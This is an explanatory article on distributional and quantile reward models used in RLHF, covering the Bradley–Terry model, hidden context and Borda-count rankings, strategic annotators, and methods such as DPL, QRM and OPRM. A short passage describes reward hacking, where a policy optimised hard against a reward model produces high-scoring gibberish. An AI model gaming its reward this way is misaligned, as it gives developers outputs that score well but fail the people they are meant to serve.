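# Distributional and quantile reward models for language model alignment

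## What does a distributional reward model output, and what does it replace?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgements from people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train the language model. The usual kind, a scalar reward model, outputs one number per answer. A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer and how probable each part of the range is.

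A range is useful because people disagree about answers, and a single number can't represent that disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some everyday examples: one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too wordy, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical question can annoy people in casual conversation.

### From comparisons to a trained model

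A completion, or response, is a language model's answer to a prompt. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to completions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to produce completions that the reward model scores highly.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes the typical RLHF procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good completions. Next, annotators compare two completions for each prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those picks. Finally, the policy generates completions for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more likely.

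Fitting scores to picks requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of completion $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, the training loss is

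$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen completion scores 2 higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The scorer is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer added on top that outputs a single number, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes.

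The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3.7 is therefore uninformative until you know what other completions scored. A score has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point to warn against reading scores as confidence levels.

The last stage maximises this objective over the policy's parameters $\theta$:

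$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's completions over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over completions that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

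The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce completions that score well but read badly. This is called reward hacking, and Dorka gives gibberish as the typical result. The penalty reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a policy against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and saw its win rate (the share of comparisons its completions won) peak at around step 600 and then decline.

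In mathematics and coding, developers can often do without a learned reward model because a program can check the answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that general-purpose training has no such check and still depends on learned scores. In the objective above, human judgement reaches the policy only through the score $r(x,y)$. If the score doesn't reflect annotators' disagreement about a completion, the policy cannot respond to that disagreement.

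### What one number loses

Suppose ten people rate a completion from 1 to 5. Two give it a 1 and eight give it a 5, so the mean is 4.2, which none of them gave.

Suppose a second completion gets a 4 from eight people and a 5 from the other two, so its mean is also 4.2. A reward model that outputs the mean gives both completions the same score, and training a policy on that score doesn't favour either. Yet a fifth of the raters gave the first completion the lowest possible rating, while nobody gave the second less than a 4.

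A distribution is a list of possible scores with the probability of each. For the first completion, the probability is 20% for a score of 1 and 80% for a score of 5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 2.56 for the first completion and 0.16 for the second.

A quantile is the score below which a stated share of the distribution lies. For discrete scores like these, it is the lowest score with at least that share of the distribution at or below it. The 0.1-quantile is 1 for the first completion and 4 for the second. The 0.5-quantile, or median, is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so ranking by medians would favor the divisive completion. Variance and the distance between two quantiles both measure spread, the width of the distribution. The distance from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile is 4 points for the first completion and 1 point for the second.

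Risk aversion means giving extra weight to the low end of the reward distribution. A risk-neutral person looks only at means and has no preference between the two completions, but a risk-averse person chooses the second. A risk-averse score, such as a low quantile, expresses that preference as a single number.

Pairwise comparisons lose the same information less visibly. Say eight of ten annotators prefer completion A to completion B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The same gap fits ten annotators who all find the pair fairly close and would each pick A four times out of five. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, which amounts to assuming the second case. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and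 colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement can then appear only as a smaller gap between scores. Two equally good completions would also produce a small gap.

Such splits are common. Wang and colleagues cite an annotator agreement rate of only about 63% on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. Fang and colleagues list four newer datasets where human annotators, or language models acting as judges, split on a substantial fraction of comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not available to the reward model, such as who the annotator was.

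### Three ways to write down a distribution

A scalar reward model already implies a distribution. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if each completion has a fixed score, the annotator perceives that score plus random noise, and the annotator picks whichever completion looks better at that moment. The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Fang and colleagues present the Bradley–Terry model in this form, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that it is a special case of a distributional model.

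The noise has the same shape and width for every completion, with a standard deviation of about 1.28 on the score scale, so a pancake recipe gets as much noise as an essay on abortion. A distributional reward model replaces this fixed width by predicting a separate distribution for each completion, wide for some and narrow for others.

There are three common formats for that prediction. The most compact is a mean and a variance, which together define a normal distribution (a bell curve). Siththaranjan and colleagues use this format in one version of their method, distributional preference learning (DPL). This format fits the ten ratings badly. A normal distribution with mean 4.2 and variance 2.56 peaks at 4.2, where there were no ratings, and puts about 31% of its probability above 5, the top of the scale. The variance shows that raters disagreed, but a normal distribution has only one peak,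 so it can't show that they split into two groups.

Another format fixes a set of score levels in advance and has the model output a probability for each. The other version of DPL uses evenly spaced levels, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses whole-number ratings. This format represents the ten ratings exactly, with 20% on level 1 and 80% on level 5. The drawback is that someone has to choose the levels, and the distribution can be no finer than they are.

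The remaining format fixes the shares and has the model predict the scores, so the output is a set of quantiles. Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predicts 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, for each rated attribute of a completion, such as helpfulness, and then combines the attributes. For the ten ratings, the four lowest quantiles would be 1 and the other fifteen would be 5. This format doesn't require choosing score levels, and it can represent raters who split into two camps. However, a grid that starts at 0.05 gives no detail about the worst 5% of judgements, which is a drawback if the aim is caution. Wang and colleagues add that the quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 0.10-quantile is higher than the predicted 0.15-quantile, and that the estimates at the extremes are unstable.

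In all of these formats, the distribution is over the score of one fixed completion to one prompt. This is easily confused with the spread of scores across the different completions a policy writes, which a scalar reward model can also produce by scoring each completion.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A spread of scores can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in judgements that more data of the same kind would not remove. If a fifth of all readers dislike a completion, a thousand ratings will show roughly the same split as ten.

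Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would reduce. For example, the estimated share of people who dislike a response has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with ten ratings and about 1.3 with a thousand.

Both founding papers model aleatoric uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues write that DPL would not necessarily converge to a single score per completion even with unlimited data, and Dorka likewise restricts QRM to variation that better data cannot reduce. Other researchers address epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian reward models, which keep a probability distribution over the reward model's internal weights instead of one setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous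 Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence bounds on the estimated reward, which show how precisely the data determine the estimate. These bounds can be very tight even for a completion on which readers are evenly split.

### Where the idea came from

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It predicts a chosen quantile of a quantity from its inputs, rather than the mean, as ordinary least squares does. It does this by minimising the pinball loss, an absolute error that weights overshooting and undershooting unequally. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) illustrates the method with CEO pay, food spending and infant birthweight. Fang and colleagues trace the mean-and-variance format further back, to a 1927 model of comparisons by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

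An agent playing a video game normally learns the expected return of each action. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. In July 2017, *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos) brought distributions into modern reinforcement learning by having the agent learn the whole distribution of the return. The paper traced this idea to work from the 1970s and 1980s. Its algorithm, C51, adjusted the probabilities of fixed return levels and got the best results of the time on a number of Atari games.

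That October, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed C51's approach by fixing the probabilities and adjusting the levels. A smoothed version improved on C51's median Atari score by 33%. Reward models later adopted both designs to represent how judgements of a fixed completion vary, rather than how Atari returns vary through chance in the game and in the agent's own moves.

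DPL followed in December 2023, then DPRM, and then QRM in September 2024. Dorka describes DPRM as learning a distribution over rewards from preference data with a different kind of loss.

Later work has mostly repaired particular weaknesses. In March 2025 Sun and colleagues kept the mean-and-variance format but measured uncertainty by how much a completion's curve overlaps with those of other completions, because they had found that a large variance alone was a poor guide. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) uses labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie its fixed levels to absolute quality. Fang and colleagues (May 2026) use coarse quality labels to fix means and variances that comparisons alone leave undetermined. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026) derives how much a cautious score should subtract for variance from the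 strength of the KL penalty, so developers need not tune the amount by hand.

In the newest design, which Wang and colleagues published at the end of September 2026, the reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, the way image generators refine noise into pictures. Each run yields one sample, and many runs build up a distribution that has no fixed format and can have as many peaks as the judgements require. One can compute a mean, a variance or any quantile from those samples.

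## What does a single score hide when annotators judge by different standards?

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that helps high school students apply to college. It trains the assistant with RLHF on feedback from its customers, asking them, among other things, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families, so most of the feedback favours other content, and the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This spares high-income students a minor annoyance but deprives low-income students of advice they need to work out how to afford college.

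Siththaranjan and colleagues made up this example to show the effect of hidden context. If 80% of customers are high-income and each loses 1 point of value by reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10 points, the average customer gains 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). A system that maximised average benefit would therefore mention the grant. But the answer that mentions it would lose 80% of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model would give it the lower score, because comparisons record which answer each customer prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

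### A utility with a missing variable

Siththaranjan and colleagues model such cases with a utility $u(a,z)$, which measures how good completion $a$ is when the hidden context is $z$. An annotator in context $z$ picks the completion with the higher utility and chooses at random if the two are equal. The reward model's training data don't include $z$, so they only show an average over contexts:

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big], \qquad O(a,b,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(a,z) > u(b,z) \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u(a,z) = u(b,z) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

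Here $\mathcal{D}_z$ is the distribution of contexts among the annotations, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. Within a context, the same completion always wins unless the two tie, so all other disagreement in the data comes from differences in the context $z$.

Four familiar problems fit this model, and almost every preference dataset has at least one of them. The hidden variable can be the annotator's identity, because developers usually pool feedback from people with different tastes. It can be the objective, since a reward model trained on all of the HH comparisons doesn't get a label for whether the annotator judged helpfulness or harmlessness. It can be information available to the annotator but not to the reward model, such as the date. Or it can be human error. If $z$ consists of one normally distributed random error per completion, the formula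 gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a standard account of noisy comparisons.

### Training ranks completions by Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a rescaled version, the average share of comparisons that a completion wins:

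$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of completions and a completion's comparison with itself counts as half a win. Their Theorem 3.1 states that Bradley–Terry training ranks completions by this number. If $r(a)$ is the learned score, then $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each completion any score. At the minimum of the training loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the ranking, this gives

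$$\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,c) = |\mathcal{A}| \cdot \mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ if it is compared with every completion once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Training therefore matches each completion's total wins, even if it can't match the result of every pair. With the other scores in the sum held at their fitted values, the left side is an increasing function of $r(a)$, and this function is the same for every completion, so a completion with more wins must have a higher score.

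This short form of the argument comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to RLHF. The survey traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and the theorem in nearly its present form to a 2009 paper on voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

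### A majority favourite that loses

In the college example the majority outvotes a minority with more at stake, so it is tempting to think that the trouble only arises when the majority is wrong about what is best on average. Proposition 3.3 shows that it can also arise when the majority is right about every pair. The proof uses three completions and the following population, where each entry is a utility:

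| Share of annotators | A | B | C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | A, B, C |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. In each pair, most annotators choose the completion with the higher expected utility. The Borda counts are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.57
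- B: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

So B gets the highest score, although A has more than twice B's expected utility and most annotators prefer A to B. B scores higher than A because it beats C so reliably.

With B's score set to 0, solving the equations gives fitted scores of about −0.15 for A and −1.17 for C. These scores predict that A beats B 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. They also predict that A beats C 74% of the time, against a true rate of 60%, and that B beats C 76% of the time, against a true rate of 90%. Each prediction is off by about 14 percentage points, but the errors cancel when each completion's win rates are added together.

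*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known defect of Borda voting, which can fail to select a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as A does here.

### When the ranking matches average utility

Bradley–Terry training sometimes ranks completions by expected utility. Let $\epsilon(a)$ be an annotator's utility for $a$ minus the average utility of $a$. By Theorem 3.2, the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if these deviations are independent and identically distributed across completions, provided that differences close to zero can occur. When every completion's utility varies around its average in the same way, the completion with the higher average also wins more often.

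This is close to the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of equal noise for every completion. The guarantee no longer applies when annotators disagree more about some completions than about others. In the table, A's utility varies by 10 points across annotators, B's by 2 and C's not at all.

Proposition 3.5 explains what happens in that case. It rewrites the Borda count as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

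where $F_z(u)$ is the share of completions whose utility in context $z$ is below $u$, with ties counting half. In other words, the Borda count converts each utility into a percentile within that annotator's own ranking and then averages the percentiles. Expected utility averages the raw utilities. With three completions, first place is worth 5/6, second place 1/2 and last place 1/6. The 60% who value A at 10 contribute 5/6 each, and they would contribute the same if they valued it at 1,000.

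If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile function is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less than they would in an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this effect in a simulation where each completion is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the utility of $a$ is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, a coin flip decides whether it is $2a$ or 0. The expected utility is therefore $a$ throughout, but the Borda count falls from 0.90 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. The completion at 1 has the highest expected utility, but its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of the completion at 0.45.

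In that simulation, the learned score happens to be cautious because it penalizes completions that people disagree about, but this isn't guaranteed. If the signs in the college example are reversed, 80% of annotators slightly prefer a completion that the other 20% consider dangerous. That completion wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although its expected utility is lower.

More comparisons would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone. By contrast, a model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings of utility converges to expected utility.

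### Why it can pay to lie

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards tactical voting, and Theorem 3.1 implies that RLHF has the same problem. In the three-completion example, A's supporters honestly rank B second and C last. If some of them claim to prefer C to B, B wins fewer comparisons while A wins as many as before. Once slightly more than 10% of all annotators do this, A gets the highest score. This can't make C win by accident, because even if all of A's supporters lied, C would score only 0.53 against A's 0.57.

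Other annotators can lie in response. The 10% who rank C first prefer B to A, so they could falsely rank B first. A's supporters would then need more than 20% of all annotators to lie in A's favor.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a better algorithm could remove annotators' incentive to misreport. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. The paper shows that two existing methods designed for diverse annotators are not strategyproof, and that for one of them a single liar can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, an annotator who disagrees with everyone else shifts the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

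The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory implies that a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by lying, must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with $k$ annotators, any such method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. As a compromise, they propose estimating each annotator's reward function separately and taking a median, which one annotator can't move far by exaggerating. Under additional assumptions, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more data.

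These proofs show what could happen, but they don't show that annotators lie in practice. The manipulation above also requires A's supporters to realise that B is the main rival. A contractor who sees random pairs and never uses the finished model probably has little reason to lie. Customers who rate an assistant they use every day have more reason, and more chances to learn what works. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) makes a similar point about people who give feedback repeatedly.

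### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

Expected utility isn't obviously better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Expected utility also needs a common scale for everyone's preferences. If one annotator's utilities are multiplied by 100, that person may decide the outcome, whereas the Borda count stays the same because the annotator's ranking hasn't changed.

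Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability. It tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and it ranks polarising answers lower. The usual complaint is that this produces bland winners. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium-length summaries get the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. Whether that is a failure depends on what developers want from a policy that must serve all three groups.

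Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far the Borda winner's average utility can fall below the highest achievable. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and annotators who each make noisy choices according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator would choose the worst possible completion over the best possible one 1% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees the Borda winner at least 1/5.5 of the highest achievable average utility. With only one comparison per person and many completions, no method can guarantee more than about 1/2.3. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller. But they leave out the KL penalty, and when the policy has to stay near a reference model, the worst-case loss from RLHF can grow exponentially as annotators' choices become less noisy.

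### What happens when the assumptions change

The 2025 and 2026 papers mostly accept the theorem but change its assumptions, starting with the uniform sampling of pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove a version for any sampling distribution, as long as the two completions in each pair are drawn independently from it. Each rival's weight in the Borda count is then its share of the sample, so the winner can depend on which completions the developers collected. In the three-completion example, B wins only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sample. If the developers add two paraphrases of B and sample all five completions equally, C's share drops to a fifth and A gets the highest score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses this sensitivity to near-duplicates. According to Halpern and colleagues, its method gives less weight to completions that have many close neighbours.

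Shirali and colleagues found a case where increasing one completion's share from 2% to 4% changes which of two others DPO prefers, even with infinite data, though the two were almost tied. They found a larger discrepancy in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Based on these estimates, the Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was no group's top choice. Average utility favoured the fourth answer, "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled also changed the Borda winner. They saw similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, but they selected this question as an illustration, so it is hard to tell how common such reversals are.

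Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to generalise the theorem to pairs whose completions are not drawn independently, and they prove that the loss of average utility can be unlimited with such pairs. This could matter in practice, because developers may deliberately pair completions that are similar or that both score well.

Labelling practices can change the voting rule too. Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks completions by how many others they beat by majority vote. This would put A first in the three-completion example, but it would not help the low-income students, because majority labels discard the 20% of votes that favoured the grant.

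In practice, a reward model's scores can't be fitted independently, because the same weights score every completion. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a completion below one that every annotator likes less. The Borda count never does this. A later proof extends the result to richer classes of reward model.

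## How is a distribution learned from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model can learn a range of scores from conflicts among comparisons, even though each comparison records only which of two completions an annotator preferred. If annotators keep making choices that narrow distributions would make very unlikely, wider distributions fit the data better.

DPL turns this into a training method. The reward model outputs a distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(a)$ for each completion $a$. To predict a comparison between $a$ and $b$, draw one score from each distribution, independently of each other (a simplification that has a cost), and call the completion with the higher score the winner:

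$$\hat{p}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[O(u_a,u_b)\big], \qquad u_a \sim \hat{\mathcal{D}}(a),\; u_b \sim \hat{\mathcal{D}}(b),$$

where $O$ is 1 if $u_a$ is higher, 0 if it is lower and 1/2 for a tie. Each draw stands for the completion's value in one hidden context, such as one annotator's opinion or one criterion. Training maximises the probability of the picks that annotators actually made, so the loss for a comparison that $a$ won is $-\log \hat{p}(a,b)$.

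### The normal version

If both distributions are normal, the difference between the two draws is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. Write $m_a$ and $s_a$ for the mean and standard deviation of $a$'s distribution, and $m_b$ and $s_b$ for those of $b$'s. The loss for a comparison that $a$ won is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi(t), \qquad t = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}},$$

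where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The Bradley–Terry loss has the logistic function in place of $\Phi$ and nothing to divide by. Here, a large spread for either completion shrinks the effective gap between them.

Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. The table shows what happens when A's standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 while B's stays at 1.

| A's standard deviation | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
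| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 0.27 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The wider distribution raises the loss by 0.20 on every label that agrees with the means and lowers it by 0.45 on every label that conflicts with them. Its average loss is lower once B wins more than about 30% of the comparisons.

The derivative of the loss shows the same thing for any values. With $\phi$ as the normal density,

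$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_a} = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \cdot \frac{(m_a - m_b)\,s_a}{(s_a^2 + s_b^2)^{3/2}}.$$

A training step narrows the distribution if the winner already has the higher mean, because the derivative is then positive, and widens it if the winner has the lower mean. The derivative is also proportional to $s_a$, so the wider of the two distributions changes more.

A single pair isn't enough to determine how wide a distribution should be, because a smaller gap between the means can have the same effect as a wider distribution. With both standard deviations at 1, a gap of 0.45 also gives A a 62% chance. Comparisons with other completions help distinguish the two. If A has a standard deviation of 3 and its rivals have 1, A beats a rival whose mean is 3 lower 83% of the time and a rival whose mean is 3 higher 17% of the time. If A's standard deviation were 1, these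 rates would be 98% and 2%. A wide distribution therefore fits a completion whose win rate depends only weakly on how good its rivals are. In a dataset like HH, which has two completions for each conversation, the reward model must learn this pattern from many similar completions.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, though developers can set one with a normalisation rule, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. In the version of DPL that uses normal distributions, the scale is also arbitrary, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 changes no prediction. A standard deviation of 3 is therefore large or small only relative to the model's other outputs.

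Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, after replacing the layer that predicts words with a linear layer. A scalar reward model needs one output from that layer, and the version that predicts a normal distribution needs just one more. Its first output is the mean. The second, $f$, gives the standard deviation as $\log(1+e^{f})$, which is always positive.

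### The categorical version

The other version of DPL has ten outputs, which a softmax function converts into probabilities for ten evenly spaced levels: 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. The loss for a comparison that $a$ won adds up every combination of levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \hat{p}(u_i \mid a)\,\hat{p}(u_j \mid b) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_i > u_j \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u_i = u_j \\ 0 & \text{if } u_i < u_j. \end{cases}$$

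In the opening example, the divisive completion has 20% of its ratings at 1 and 80% at 5, while the other has 80% at 4 and 20% at 5. If the levels are the ratings 1 to 5, there is a 64% chance that the divisive completion draws a 5 and the other draws a 4. There is a 16% chance that both draw a 5, a tie that counts as half a win. The divisive completion's predicted win rate is therefore 72%, although the two means are equal.

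The normal version always favours the completion with the higher mean, so it would predict 50% for these two, whose means are equal. To fit a 72% win rate, it would have to raise the divisive completion's mean. The categorical version can represent a completion that wins most of its comparisons without being better on average, as in the college admissions example.

A distributional reward model can represent cyclic preferences, which no model that predicts winners from one number per completion can do. For example, suppose completion A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

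This flexibility made training less stable, so Siththaranjan and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one level has all the probability and about 2.30 when all ten levels are equally likely. The bonus lowers the loss by at most about 0.23, for a completion with a uniform distribution, and by about 0.07 for one split evenly between two levels. It rewards spread whether or not annotators disagreed, so some of the spread in the categorical version's output comes from the bonus.

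### A simulation with a known answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on their coin-flip simulation, where a completion $a$ of 0.8 or more has a utility of either $2a$ or 0. The true standard deviation of utility is 0 below 0.8 and $a$ above it. The scalar model's scores dropped at 0.8, which on its own looks like a drop in quality. DPL produced high-variance distributions above 0.8, so it identified where the coin flip affected utility without observing the outcome.

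This test is easy because there is only one input number and the hidden variable switches on at a sharp boundary. A reward model for language has to predict from the text alone which completions people will disagree about. The researchers left open the question of when DPL estimates the distribution accurately.

They also defined a summary of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. In ordinary regression, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in an outcome that the inputs explain. The version for DPL is

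$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\mu(a)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\mu(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[\hat{\mathcal{D}}(a)]\big]},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the mean of the predicted distribution and $a$ is a completion picked uniformly at random. The numerator measures how much the means differ between completions. The extra term in the denominator is the average variance within a completion's own distribution. An $r^2$ of 1 means that every completion has a single definite score, and $1-r^2$ is the share of the variance that DPL attributes to hidden context.

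For the true utilities in the simulation, the means have a variance of about 0.083 and the average variance within a completion is about 0.163, which gives an $r^2$ of 0.34. The coin affects a fifth of the completions but accounts for two thirds of the variance. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves $r^2$ unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary units. The entropy bonus tends to lower the categorical version's $r^2$ because it widens the distributions.

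A high predicted variance for a single completion suggests that people might disagree about it, so the researchers encourage developers to read the highest-variance completions before deploying a model to see what the disagreement might be about. On real preference data, they used $r^2$ to check whether DPL detected that a dataset mixed two labelling criteria.

### Ratings from the language model's own vocabulary

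The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduced in February 2026, uses a similar categorical loss but doesn't add an output layer. It places the prompt and completion in a template with an instruction to give a score from 1 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). OPRM takes the probabilities of the nine digits at the point where the score should appear and rescales them to add up to 1.

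If the digits 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5% and the remaining probability is on other tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The completion's score is the weighted average, 7.5. The scale stops at 9 because most models store each digit as one token but need several tokens for larger numbers.

The language model already treats 8 as better than 3 to some extent, so training starts from a meaningful scale. In an inference test of 32-billion-parameter models, OPRM took 2.1 minutes and a Bradley–Terry model took 5.5 minutes. OPRM was faster because it runs on standard, highly optimised software for language models.

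The predicted probability that the chosen completion $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j),$$

where $p_c(i)$ and $p_r(j)$ are the probabilities of ratings $i$ and $j$ for the two completions. This is a closed-form sum, while the continuous version of the method needs an integral that developers would have to estimate by random sampling. The continuous version becomes the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two draws always follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, centred on the gap between two scalar scores.

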